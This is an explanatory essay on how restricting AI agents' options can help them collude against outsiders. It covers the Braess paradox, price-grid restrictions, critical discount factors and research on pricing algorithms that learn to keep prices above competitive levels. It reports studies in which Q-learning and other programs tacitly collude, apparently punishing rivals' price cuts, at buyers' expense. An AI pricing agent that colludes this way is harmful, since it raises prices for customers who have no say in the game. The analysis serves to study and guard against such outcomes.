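# When restricting AI agents' options enables collusion against third parties

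## Why removing options can help a group and hurt outsiders

In game theory, an agent is anyone or anything that chooses among moves, such as a driver picking a route, a shop picking a price, or a program that does either for someone. An agent's action space is the set of moves available to it. A restriction removes moves from that set, or limits when or how the agent may make them. It can be a law, a platform's rule, a technical limit like a price field that takes only whole dollars, or a commitment the agent cannot take back.

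An agent that acts alone loses nothing by having an extra option, since it can ignore it. But in a group, each agent's options affect what the others do, and all of them can end up worse off because of a move that each is free to make. Removing that move can help the whole group. Some researchers who work on systems of many AI agents therefore limit what the agents can do, instead of retraining them or paying them to behave.

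But the group may not include everyone who bears the consequences. When the agents are sellers, one way they hurt each other is by undercutting prices, which benefits their customers. Those customers are a third party because the agents' moves affect them, but they have no move or say in the game. A restriction of the kind that speeds up drivers can therefore leave buyers paying more. Not every restriction on prices does this, and some make high prices harder to maintain.

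Comparing a game before and after a restriction requires a prediction of what the agents will do. The usual starting point is the one-shot equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium of the game played once, which is a set of moves where no agent can gain by changing only its own move. This outcome need not be good for anyone.

### A shortcut that slows every driver

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known example in 1968. In its standard version, 4,000 drivers travel from a start to an end through either town A or town B. The road from the start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The road from A to the end is wide and takes 45 minutes however many drivers use it. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly between the routes, because if one were faster, some drivers would switch to it. Each narrow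 road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 65 minutes.

Now suppose the authorities build a link from A to B, so short that crossing it takes practically no time. A driver can now take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The first driver to try this arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow, and switching remains worthwhile however many do, because even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide one. So everybody takes both narrow roads, and every trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85. Closing the link saves each driver 15 minutes.

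Closing the link works because it removes each driver's temptation to use it. The drivers could in principle get the same result by agreeing not to use the link, but any single driver who broke the agreement would save about 25 minutes, and with 4,000 drivers the agreement seems unlikely to last.

Something like this seems to happen on real roads. After Stuttgart invested in its road network in 1969, traffic did not improve until the city closed a newly built section, and traffic in Seoul sped up when the city removed an expressway. Both cases fit the theory, but they are not clean tests, since other things change when a city rebuilds its roads.

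A common measure of the damage is the price of anarchy. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, define it as the players' total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss that any set of moves could give. In the road example with the link open, it is about 1.24. A planner who could assign every driver a route would send 500 of them over the link and bring the average down to 64.7 minutes, so closing the link is not quite optimal. Both totals in the ratio count only the players' losses. That is mostly harmless for drivers on a road network, although closing the link could also affect people who live beside the roads that stay open.

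### Restrictions as a way to coordinate AI agents

Oesterle and Sharon (2023), in *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, generalize the idea of closing a road. In their model, a restriction can be any subset of the action space. All players are limited to the actions in that subset, and the game is otherwise unchanged. A "social utility" function gives every outcome a score. The designer looks for the subset whose worst equilibrium has the highest score, because nobody can tell in advance which equilibrium the agents will settle into.

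They prove that a restriction can raise this worst score only if it removes at least one move that the players make in the worst equilibrium, because otherwise that equilibrium remains. Their search algorithm uses this result. It finds the current equilibrium, removes a small interval of the action space around a move that some player makes in it, computes the equilibrium of what is left, and repeats until no moves remain. It then returns the best restriction it found.

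The method is attractive partly because it needs no money. The more common approach changes the agents' rewards through tolls, fines or bonuses, and some of these schemes charge different agents different amounts for the same move. *RAISE the Bar* (Oesterle, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in simulated traffic. Closing roads cut travel times about as much as tolls that adjusted to congestion, and treated drivers more equally. *DRAMA at the PettingZoo* provides software for the method, extending a widely used interface for training groups of learning agents so that a developer can change which actions the agents can take as they run.

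Restrictions can also hurt the players themselves. Oesterle, Grams and their co-authors give three small cases in which two players each choose among moves a, b and c. In one game both players choose c and earn 1 each, although they would earn 2 each if both chose b. Forbidding c moves them to b and doubles their total earnings. Forbidding a instead changes nothing, because neither player was going to choose it. In a different game both players choose c and earn 4 each, and forbidding c leaves them with 2 each. So fewer options don't always help, and a designer has to work out the new equilibrium each time.

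None of these cases involves anyone outside the game, but some of the systems researchers have in mind do. Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues give the example of electronic trading platforms. The platform does not control the programs that trade on it, but it may have its own goal, such as stable prices, and it learns which moves to forbid to reach that goal. Whether this is good for the platform's customers depends on what the goal includes.

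Oesterle and Sharon's second test case is a market, and it shows how easily an analysis can overlook the customers. Two producers each choose how much of the same good to make. The price is 120 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 12 to make. In the one-shot equilibrium, each producer makes 36 units and earns 1,296. If a rule caps each producer at 27 units, each earns 1,458, or 12.5% more. Oesterle and Sharon write that, since both producers gain, the example "makes a very strong case for using such restrictions".

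The cap is harder to justify for the buyers, because it raises the price from 48 to 66. The combined output of 54 units is what a monopolist would choose, and a cartel that divided the market equally would pick the same cap. The restriction counts as socially optimal only because social utility in this example is the sum of the two producers' profits. The definitions allow any scoring function, so a designer could include the buyers. Still, the sum of the players' payoffs is the obvious default, and it gives sensible answers for roads.

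Methods that don't change the action space have the same problem. In Gemp and colleagues' method, each agent learns to mix the other agents' losses into its own until the group reaches a compromise. This would make drivers more considerate of each other, but two sellers who gave each other's profit the same weight as their own would set prices as if they were one firm.

### The same temptation in a market

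A pricing game makes the comparison with the road more exact. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Each sets a whole-number price of at least 1. Buyers purchase 10 − p units in total, where p is the lower price. The cheaper seller makes all the sales, or the two split them equally if their prices are the same.

At a price of p, the seller or sellers who get the market take in p × (10 − p) in total. This total is 9 at a price of 1, 16 at 2, 21 at 3, 24 at 4 and 25 at 5, and it falls at higher prices. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is therefore 5, and at that price each seller earns 12.5.

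If the game is played only once, each seller has a reason to undercut the other. When one charges 5, the other can charge 4, take the whole market and earn 24. If both charge 4, they earn 12 each, and either could earn 21 by charging 3. Undercutting also raises a seller's profit from 10.5 to 16 when both charge 3, and from 8 to 9 when both charge 2. When both charge 1, neither gains by changing its price, because no lower price exists and a seller who charges more sells nothing. So in the one-shot equilibrium, both sellers charge 1, the competitive price, and earn 4.5 each.

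Economists call this kind of rivalry Bertrand competition. In the textbook version described by Orland (2025), sellers are identical, with no fixed costs and a constant cost per unit. In a single round, they should price at that cost and make no profit. The sellers here make a small profit at a price of 1 only because they cannot lower their prices in smaller steps.

The incentives are similar to those on the road. Each seller has a shortcut, which is to price just below the other, and taking it is profitable as long as the other seller keeps its price. When both take it, they get 4.5 each instead of the 12.5 they would have had if neither did. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) group Braess's network with the prisoner's dilemma and the Bertrand duopoly, as games where selfish play leads to an equilibrium that all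 the players would like to escape.

The two examples differ in where the gain comes from. Closing the link saves drivers time that congestion was wasting, without taking anything from anyone else. When undercutting stops, the sellers' joint takings rise from 9 to 25 at the buyers' expense, since buyers now pay 25 for 5 units instead of 9 for 9 units. A score that covers only the players misses the buyers' loss. Carissimo and colleagues mention research in which learning programs did better than the one-shot equilibrium in a pricing game, which means higher prices for buyers. They count this among "better social outcomes", alongside results from the prisoner's dilemma.

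### How much patience collusion takes

Sellers usually set prices repeatedly, so each can base its next price on what the others did last time. This can sustain high prices that would collapse in a single round. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission, explains that sellers keep the price high because each expects a cut to bring retaliation. This expectation deters cuts only if the loss from retaliation would outweigh the quick profit from the cut, and if retaliating would be in the other sellers' own interest once the cut had happened.

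Sellers can reach this point with or without talking to each other. A cartel is a group of rivals who agree to limit competition. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement or communication. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that this need not involve collusion in the legal sense, and suggest that lawyers might do better to call it tacit coordination. The distinction between cartels and tacit collusion matters a great deal in court but much less for sellers' incentives, since cartel members are also tempted to undercut each other and must also be deterred by the prospect of losing future profit. Tacit collusion can also involve software, because pricing algorithms can learn to charge high prices without being instructed to.

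The arithmetic needs three numbers for each seller:

- C is the profit per period from colluding.
- D is the profit from undercutting, in the period when it happens.
- N is the profit per period in the punishment equilibrium, the one-shot equilibrium to which the sellers return after somebody undercuts.

It also needs the discount factor δ, the weight that a seller puts on profit one period later. With δ = 0.9, a dollar in the next period counts as 90 cents now, a dollar in the period after that as 81 cents, and so on. A seller who colludes for ever earns C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A seller who undercuts earns D once and N in every later period, which adds up to D + δN/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good when

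C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest weight on future profit at which colluding is more profitable than undercutting. The numerator is the extra profit a seller gains by undercutting, and the denominator is the undercutting profit minus the punishment profit. A lower critical discount factor means that less patient sellers can collude.

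In the two-seller game, C is 12.5, D is 24 and N is 4.5, so the critical discount factor is 11.5/19.5, or about 0.59. Ivaldi and colleagues get 1/2 in the textbook case with continuous prices, because undercutting slightly doubles a seller's profit and punishment then reduces it to zero. The critical discount factor is higher in the whole-number game mainly because the punishment is milder. A seller can always match a price of 1 and earn 4.5, so no threat can push its profit below that. If punishment could reduce profit to zero, the critical discount factor would be 0.48.

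A third seller would raise the critical discount factor in this game from 0.59 to 0.75, because each seller would have a smaller share of the collusive profit to protect and more to gain by taking the rest. If sellers discount the future only because money earns interest, 0.59 corresponds to an interest rate of about 70% between one price decision and the next. Sellers who reprice every day or every minute face far lower rates between decisions, so their discount factors are well above 0.59. For them, the critical discount factor is more useful as a measure of how well collusion could survive delays, confusion or the risk that the market will end. For learning programs, the discount factor is also a setting that the programmer chooses. Carissimo and colleagues set it to 0.8 for their simulated drivers in one experiment and 0 in another.

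The critical discount factor determines which prices sellers could sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues say that theory does not predict whether a given industry will settle on one of those prices, or which one. A restriction that lowers the factor therefore makes collusion possible for more sellers, but they may still not collude.

### It depends on which prices go missing

Now suppose a platform lets the sellers use only some of the whole-number prices. The prices an agent may choose from form its price grid, and a grid is coarse when the gaps between prices are large. In all four versions of the game in the table, the sellers try to hold the price at 5 and punish undercutting by returning to the lowest price the rules allow.

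| Allowed prices | One-shot equilibrium prices | C | D | N | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and up | 1 | 12.5 | 24 | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1 and 3 | 12.5 | 21 | 4.5 | 0.52 |
| 1, 5 | 1 and 5 | 12.5 | 9 | 4.5 | none needed |
| 3, 4, 5 and up | 3 | 12.5 | 24 | 10.5 | 0.85 |

With only 1, 3 and 5 on the list, a seller who wants to undercut a price of 5 has to go down to 3. That earns 21, instead of the 24 the seller could earn by undercutting to 4 on the full list. Sellers can still threaten to drop the price to 1, so the critical discount factor falls to 8.5/16.5, or about 0.52. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.55 can therefore hold the price at 5, which they could not do with the full list.

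This result depends on the threat being believable. The coarse grid has a second one-shot equilibrium, at 3, because a seller who undercuts 3 must now drop all the way to 1 and would earn 9 instead of 10.5. After a price war begins, both sellers would rather be at 3 than at 1. If each expects the other to stop at 3, the punishment profit is 10.5 instead of 4.5, and the critical discount factor becomes 0.81. So a coarser grid makes undercutting less profitable, but it can also weaken the punishment by letting a price war stop at a higher price, and the second effect can outweigh the first. The second equilibrium also means that buyers may pay 3 even if nobody colludes.

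With only 1 and 5 on the list, a seller who undercuts must charge 1 and earns 9, which is less than the 12.5 from staying at 5. Both sellers charging 5 is therefore an equilibrium even if they play only once. They need no patience, threats or memory of past prices to sustain it, so someone searching their records would find no punishment scheme. This makes the case hard to classify, because 5 is a competitive price judged by the equilibria of the restricted game but the monopoly price in the original game.

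However, a price of 1 also remains an equilibrium, since if both sellers start there, neither gains by changing its price alone. Oesterle and Sharon's test looks only at the worst equilibrium for the players, so it would not count this restriction as an improvement. The example also depends on having two sellers. With three, each would earn 8.33 at a price of 5, so cutting the price to 1 for a profit of 9 would again be worthwhile, though the critical discount factor in repeated play would be only 0.11.

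A price floor of 3 has the opposite effect. The sellers can still undercut 5 by charging 4, so undercutting is as tempting as before, but the floor limits how severely they can punish it. The worst punishment is now a price of 3, which leaves the undercutting seller a profit of 10.5, only slightly less than the 12.5 from colluding. The critical discount factor rises to 11.5/13.5, or about 0.85, and collusion at 5 becomes much harder to sustain.

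Whether buyers should welcome such a floor depends on what the sellers would have done without it. If they would have competed, the floor raises the price from 1 to 3 for certain. If they would have colluded at 5 and their discount factor is, say, 0.7, the floor lowers the price to 3, because they can no longer sustain any steady price above 3. There is some evidence that floors can affect behaviour in this direction. *Price Floors and Competition* (Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment in which competitors earned less in total with a floor than without one, although in theory the floor allowed them higher profits. Part of the paper's explanation is that people respond to how threatening an equilibrium is, and a floor makes the equilibrium less threatening.

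The number of options a restriction removes is a poor guide to its effect. Banning 4 and 2 lowers the critical discount factor, because it removes the profitable ways to undercut and leaves the threat of punishment in place. Banning 1 and 2 also removes two prices from the bottom half of the list, but it raises the critical discount factor, because it weakens the threat and undercutting is still tempting.

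### Three ways a restriction can help sellers collude

The price grid most directly changes the gain from undercutting, D − C. Small cuts are the most tempting because they win the whole market while giving up almost nothing on each unit sold. Any rule that forbids small cuts forces a seller to give up more on each unit to win those customers. This effect is stronger when there are fewer price steps between the collusive price and the punishment price. The rule may have nothing to do with collusion; a platform might round prices just to keep its pages tidy.

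A restriction can also make undercutting easier or quicker to detect. The formula above assumes that a seller sees a price cut after one period. If detection takes two periods, the undercutter earns 24 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.59, which puts the critical discount factor at 0.77. With four periods it is 0.88. Sellers may also be unsure whether a rival has cut its price. Ivaldi and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each seller sees only its own price and sales, and demand sometimes vanishes by chance. A seller with no customers cannot tell whether demand has vanished or a rival has undercut it. If it always assumed that demand had vanished, the rival could undercut every time without being punished. So the sellers have to start a price war whenever one of them has no customers, even if nobody undercut.

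Those wars are expensive and make collusion harder to sustain. With continuous prices and wars that never end, the critical discount factor in this model is 1/(2(1 − μ)), where μ is the chance that demand vanishes. It is 0.5 when μ is zero and 0.625 when μ is 20%. Once μ passes 50%, sellers can't sustain collusion however patient they are. If they could see each other's prices directly, the critical discount factor would return to 0.5, since they would have no reason to start a price war when demand vanished by chance.

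Simple pricing rules that permit only a few prices make a rival's price easier to read and prevent a seller from disguising a cut as a small adjustment. Ivaldi and colleagues report that record companies have been accused of using simple pricing grids for this purpose, with a handful of price categories instead of a separate price for each artist or composition. They also cite a theoretical result by Jullien and Rey that producers can dictate retail prices to make them more uniform across local markets, so that departures from a collusive price stand out. These examples show that the idea predates pricing algorithms, though an accusation and a model do not establish how often companies do this.

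Sellers who cannot talk still have to settle on the same price. On the full list of whole numbers, two sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 could sustain any steady price from 2 to 8. Until they match, a seller who guesses too high sells nothing. If the list is 1, 3 and 5, they have two prices above 1 to choose from, and if it is 1 and 5, they have only one. Economists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point, and a short list of prices can create one unintentionally.

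A rule about timing can have a similar effect. If all sellers may change their prices only on Monday mornings, a seller who wants to lead the price up knows when its rivals can follow. But the same rule gives a seller who undercuts the others a full week before they can respond, and Ivaldi and colleagues find that collusion is easier to sustain when sellers can adjust prices often. So a fixed schedule may help sellers reach a high price but make it harder for them to maintain it.

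This last effect is the hardest of the three to quantify, because the critical discount factor is calculated on the assumption that the sellers have already found their price. Ivaldi and colleagues thought it intuitive that sellers would find it harder to reach a common understanding if there were more of them or if they knew less about each other's prices and output, but they found little research to support this. They also point out that sellers with no explicit agreement may not know whether, for instance, a Christmas promotion departs from the common understanding. That doubt would not arise on a platform that did not allow promotions.

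## How pricing algorithms learn to charge high prices

Patient sellers can sustain many different prices, and theory does not predict which one they will reach. Researchers therefore let pricing programs that learn by trial and error compete in simulated markets, and record the prices they reach. Most of this work uses a method called Q-learning, which usually leads to supracompetitive prices (prices above the competitive level). Researchers disagree about why these prices stay high, and several other learning methods lead to lower prices.

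### A table of prices and their values

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each price on its price grid. A state is the stored information the program uses to pick a price. In most of the experiments below, that is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. The number in each cell estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state and then charging whichever price has the highest estimate in each later state. The discount factor δ again sets the weight on later profit.

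A program with this kind of memory can retaliate. Suppose the row for "I charged 5 and my rival charged 4" has its largest number in the column for 3. The program will then respond to the rival's cut by charging 3. It can learn this response without anyone writing it as a rule. A program without memory has only one row, so its price cannot depend on what its rival just did.

In each period the program goes through four steps:

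1. It finds the row for the current state.
2. With probability 1 − ε, it charges the price with the largest number in that row. With probability ε, it picks a price at random, which gives it information about prices it would otherwise ignore.
3. It observes its profit and the new state.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used.

The update moves the old number part of the way toward a new estimate. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, gives the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

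Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the old state, a is the price, π is the profit and s′ is the new state. The maximum is the largest number in the new state's row. The learning rate α determines how far the old number moves.

For example, two sellers in the whole-number game from the previous section might both have been charging 5, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9. The program's estimate for staying at 5 is 125, the value of earning 12.5 per period forever. Its cell for charging 4 holds 130, so it tries 4 and earns 24. But the largest number in the row for the new state is only 80, so the new estimate is 24 + 0.9 × 80 = 96. The cell for undercutting therefore falls to 0.85 × 130 + 0.15 × 96 = 124.9, slightly below the 125 for staying at 5.

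Programmers usually let ε shrink over time. A common choice is ε = e^(−βt), where t counts the periods and β sets how fast ε shrinks. The program starts out choosing entirely at random. With β at four millionths, it still chooses at random 14% of the time after 500,000 periods and 2% after a million.

A single Q-learning program in an environment with fixed rules will find the best policy if it tries every action in every situation often enough. Two programs that learn against each other have no such guarantee, because each one's environment includes a rival whose behaviour keeps changing. They may never settle on fixed policies, and if they do, either policy may earn much less than the best response to the other.

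### The experiment that started the debate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs compete in a market with logit demand. In this model, a seller who cuts its price gains customers gradually instead of taking the whole market at once. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

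where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents buying from neither seller. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925.

The price grid had 15 equally spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each program remembered one period, so its table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They stopped a session once neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions reached that point.

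The collusion index measures where the final price lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price:

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

The collusion index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues use the same formula with profits in place of prices to calculate what they call the profit gain. The two measures can differ a lot. In the whole-number game, a price of 3 has a collusion index of 0.5. Each seller earns 10.5 at that price, compared with 4.5 at the competitive price and 12.5 at the monopoly price, so the profit gain is 0.75. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so sellers can get most of the extra profit without raising their prices all the way to the monopoly level.

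Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of between 70% and 90% across all the learning rates and exploration speeds they tried, and 85% at the settings they studied most closely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and found an average collusion index of 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. If both sellers charge that price, the demand formula implies a profit gain of 86%, which agrees closely with the earlier 85%. Buyers then pay about 20% more than the competitive price, and the share who buy from neither seller rises from 6% to 17%.

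The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Calvano and colleagues point out that the tables also grow with each added seller, to over 750,000 cells with four, so poorer learning may explain some of the decline.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs charged high prices only because they had failed to learn. After the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, to the level that maximised its immediate profit. The rival, which was free to follow its table, typically cut its own price in the next period. The first program also kept its price low, although it was no longer forced to. Both then raised their prices back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first program lost more profit from the cut than it gained.

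Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, which would make this full tacit collusion. Some of the results support that conclusion. After a small forced price cut, both programs priced even lower in the next period, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. Prices also came close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, for example, the profit gain was only 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could be because the competitive price was not exactly on the price grid.

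### Does the threat of retaliation keep prices high?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this interpretation on 1,024 pairs of programs. They trained each pair in the same market for two million periods and then switched learning off, so that each program followed a fixed table. They replicated Calvano and colleagues' main result. After they forced one program to cut its price, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of them.

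They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded much as it had to a price cut, lowering its own price from about 1.78 to about 1.51 before prices recovered. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response in this market. A seller trying to protect a high price seems to have little reason to start a price war when its rival charges more. This evidence is not conclusive, though, because in theory a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the expected price, including an increase.

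The return to high prices also does not by itself show that the programs are restoring a collusive arrangement. Once both tables are fixed, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state. In 914 of the pairs, every state eventually led to the same price pair or the same cycle, so prices would have come back after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their starting prices in 70% of trials. Training made the return more reliable and about three times as fast.

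In another test, the programs faced a scripted opponent that began at a high price and would switch permanently to the competitive price if it was undercut. A seller that understood this threat would not undercut the opponent, but 77% of the programs did so within four periods.

Next, the researchers paired programs that had trained with different partners. The average collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test in which the programs kept learning, and the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering much of the loss. What a program has learned therefore works mainly with its own partner, so a program trained in one place is unlikely to bring high prices to another. This result alone doesn't rule out punishment, since members of two human cartels might also misread each other's signals.

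The most damaging result for the punishment account is that retaliation made a single price cut unprofitable, but a seller that planned several moves ahead could still have gained. With the rival's table fixed, its response to every pair of prices is known, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the most profitable plan against it. On average, that plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own behaviour. Both programs were already doing the best they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs of programs. One likely reason is that these price wars are short and fairly mild, whereas the critical discount factor assumes a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium.

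This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' check, which found that in about half the sessions both programs ended up responding optimally to each other along the path they actually followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the check considered only one price change at a time, after which the program went back to its old behaviour. They seem to be right, since Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which gives the value of a fixed policy but not of the best one. The training also differed, and when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but a gain of that size would still attract a competent rival.

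The programs' retaliation makes the simplest price cut unprofitable, but it does not explain why they never find a better one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the programs stop exploring. As exploration fades, the programs keep visiting the same few states, and the rest of the table stays close to its starting values.

Buyers pay the same price whichever account is right, but the difference matters to a designer who wants to restrict the programs. If prices are high because the programs never learned what undercutting would earn, the critical discount factor is less useful, and a restriction will work partly by changing what the programs learn. In the same audit, for example, a finer price grid lowered prices, apparently because it gave the programs more to explore.

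### How two programs can make the same mistake

Programs without memory cannot punish each other, yet they sometimes cooperate too. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how with a simple game. Two players have $2 each and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, both get $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. When only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium when the game is played once is for both to keep it.

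A Q-learning program without memory needs only two numbers here, one for the value of investing and one for the value of keeping. While both programs invest, each one's number for investing settles close to $3.60 per round. Occasionally one program tries keeping and earns $3.80, so its number for keeping gradually overtakes its number for investing, and it switches. The other soon switches too, because investing pays badly when only one program does it.

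Both programs now earn $2. They update the number for keeping almost every round, so it falls quickly. But they rarely try investing, so the number for investing still largely reflects the time when both of them invested. It is soon the larger of the two again, and both programs go back to investing. The cycle then repeats, with the programs cooperating most of the time.

Each program wrongly attributes to its own investing a payoff that also depended on the other program investing. The cycle continues because both programs make this error at about the same time. They experiment independently, but their estimates are correlated because each program's payoff depends on both moves. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling and prove that it can also keep prices above the competitive level in a Bertrand market.

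More frequent experiments can break the cycle. For two programs that start with the same numbers, and treating time as continuous, Banchio and Mantegazza show that the cooperative outcome exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The programs must experiment at least 18% of the time to rule it out when g is 1.2, and at least 67% of the time when g is 1.8 and joint investment pays much better. Alternatively, the programs can update their estimates for every move at the same speed. No estimate can then stay out of date while the others change, so the cycle disappears.

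Coupling probably explains only part of Calvano and colleagues' result. In their market, programs without memory ended up close to the competitive price, and about two thirds of the pairs with memory settled on constant prices instead of cycling. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a related process that fits the constant prices better. When experimentation ends, the programs keep charging whatever prices they have reached, without having learned what undercutting would earn. The paper gives conditions under which high prices persist and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge, for any number of sellers and any finite price grid.

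### Programs that learn to compete

If outdated estimates keep prices high, better estimates should bring them down. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares two ways of updating estimates. In asynchronous learning, which standard Q-learning uses, a program updates only its estimate for the price it charged. In synchronous learning, it also calculates what each other price would have earned and updates those estimates too. In the whole-number game, a synchronous program that had just charged 5 against a rival's 5 could calculate that 4 would have earned 24, without trying it.

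In a simple market, synchronous learning could lead to competitive prices, and asynchronous learning to prices close to the monopoly level. The programs are otherwise alike, so the comparison isolates the effect of not knowing what profits other prices would have earned. However, a seller can calculate those profits only if it knows its rivals' prices and how buyers respond to prices. The programs compared are also short-sighted, so the comparison does not test whether a program that considers future profit might still learn to collude through threats.

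Simpler programs often compete too. A bandit algorithm learns how much profit each price brings, but it keeps no state, so it can't respond to the last move. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* studies algorithms that almost never choose a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's. It proves that they end up close to the one-shot equilibrium when sellers are alike and demand is either linear or goes entirely to the cheapest seller. In experiments, most other common bandit algorithms did the same.

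The exception was when all the sellers used the same version of a method called upper confidence bound, which picks the price with the highest profit that still seems plausible given past results. The method makes no random choices, so identical copies tend to try the same prices at the same time and rarely see what undercutting would earn. When a seller with a different algorithm joined, prices soon became competitive. The paper concludes that people often overstate the risk of algorithmic collusion, which it defines as any prices above the competitive level that learning programs produce, with or without punishment.

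Prices that move together can also mislead programs that estimate a demand curve. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers who estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rivals. In one example, a seller's demand is 2.5 − p + 0.4q, where p is its own price and q is its rival's, and there are no costs. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08.

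Suppose the two prices always happen to rise and fall together. When a seller raises its price by 1, its sales drop by only 0.6, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. Each seller therefore estimates its demand as 2.5 − 0.6p. The price that maximises revenue under this estimate is 2.5/1.2, or 2.08, which is the monopoly price. If the sellers vary their prices independently, each can measure the true effect of its own price, and they move toward 1.56.

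Wu and Zeevi prove that prices become competitive if all sellers ignore each other but keep experimenting at a steady rate. If the experiments fade, prices can settle anywhere from near the competitive level to near the monopoly level. Wu and Zeevi doubt that ignoring rivals is a reliable way to collude, because a seller who takes rivals' prices into account earns more than one who does not. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that simple programs that ignore rivals can systematically reach high prices without threats. That would be consistent with Wu and Zeevi's results if the sellers stop experimenting too soon.

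### Faster programs and human sellers

The main practical objection to the Q-learning experiments is that the programs learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle when run with settings from the middle of the range tested. At one price an hour, that would take about 97 years. Profits began to rise well before the programs settled, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But the re-matching results make it doubtful how much that training would help against an unfamiliar rival.

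Newer methods learn faster by replacing the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns about one price to nearby prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested one of these methods, soft actor-critic, in Calvano and colleagues' market. The algorithm reached prices above the competitive level in about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years if prices change hourly. In 36% of the tests, undercutting the rival for one period was unprofitable because the rival retaliated. In most of the other tests, undercutting was profitable, but usually by only a few hundredths of a percent.

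These programs were less successful at raising prices than Q-learning. Their average profit gain was about 30%, while sellers choosing prices at random from the same range would have gained 40%, so the profits alone are weak evidence of collusion. The retaliation is better evidence, but Frick's main test again uses a single price cut. When Frick repeated the cut for five periods, 83% of the previously unprofitable deviations remained unprofitable. A calculation like Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's might still find a profitable deviation.

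Other results with neural networks are hard to reconcile. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that table-based Q-learning tended to produce higher prices than two newer methods, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Prices under the newer methods were generally closer to the one-shot equilibrium, and prices were even more competitive when the sellers used different methods. But Frick reports that PPO reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A regulator can therefore learn little from an algorithm's name without also knowing its settings and the market in which it runs.

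Whether programs make buyers worse off also depends on what people would have charged. Werner had people and trained Q-learning programs set prices in the same market, with 60 buyers who would each pay up to 4 for one unit. With two sellers, prices were highest when both were programs, and were similar whether one or both sellers were people. With three sellers, markets with one program were more competitive than markets with only people. Prices could exceed those in all-human markets when most sellers were programs, especially if the people were inexperienced.

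### German petrol stations

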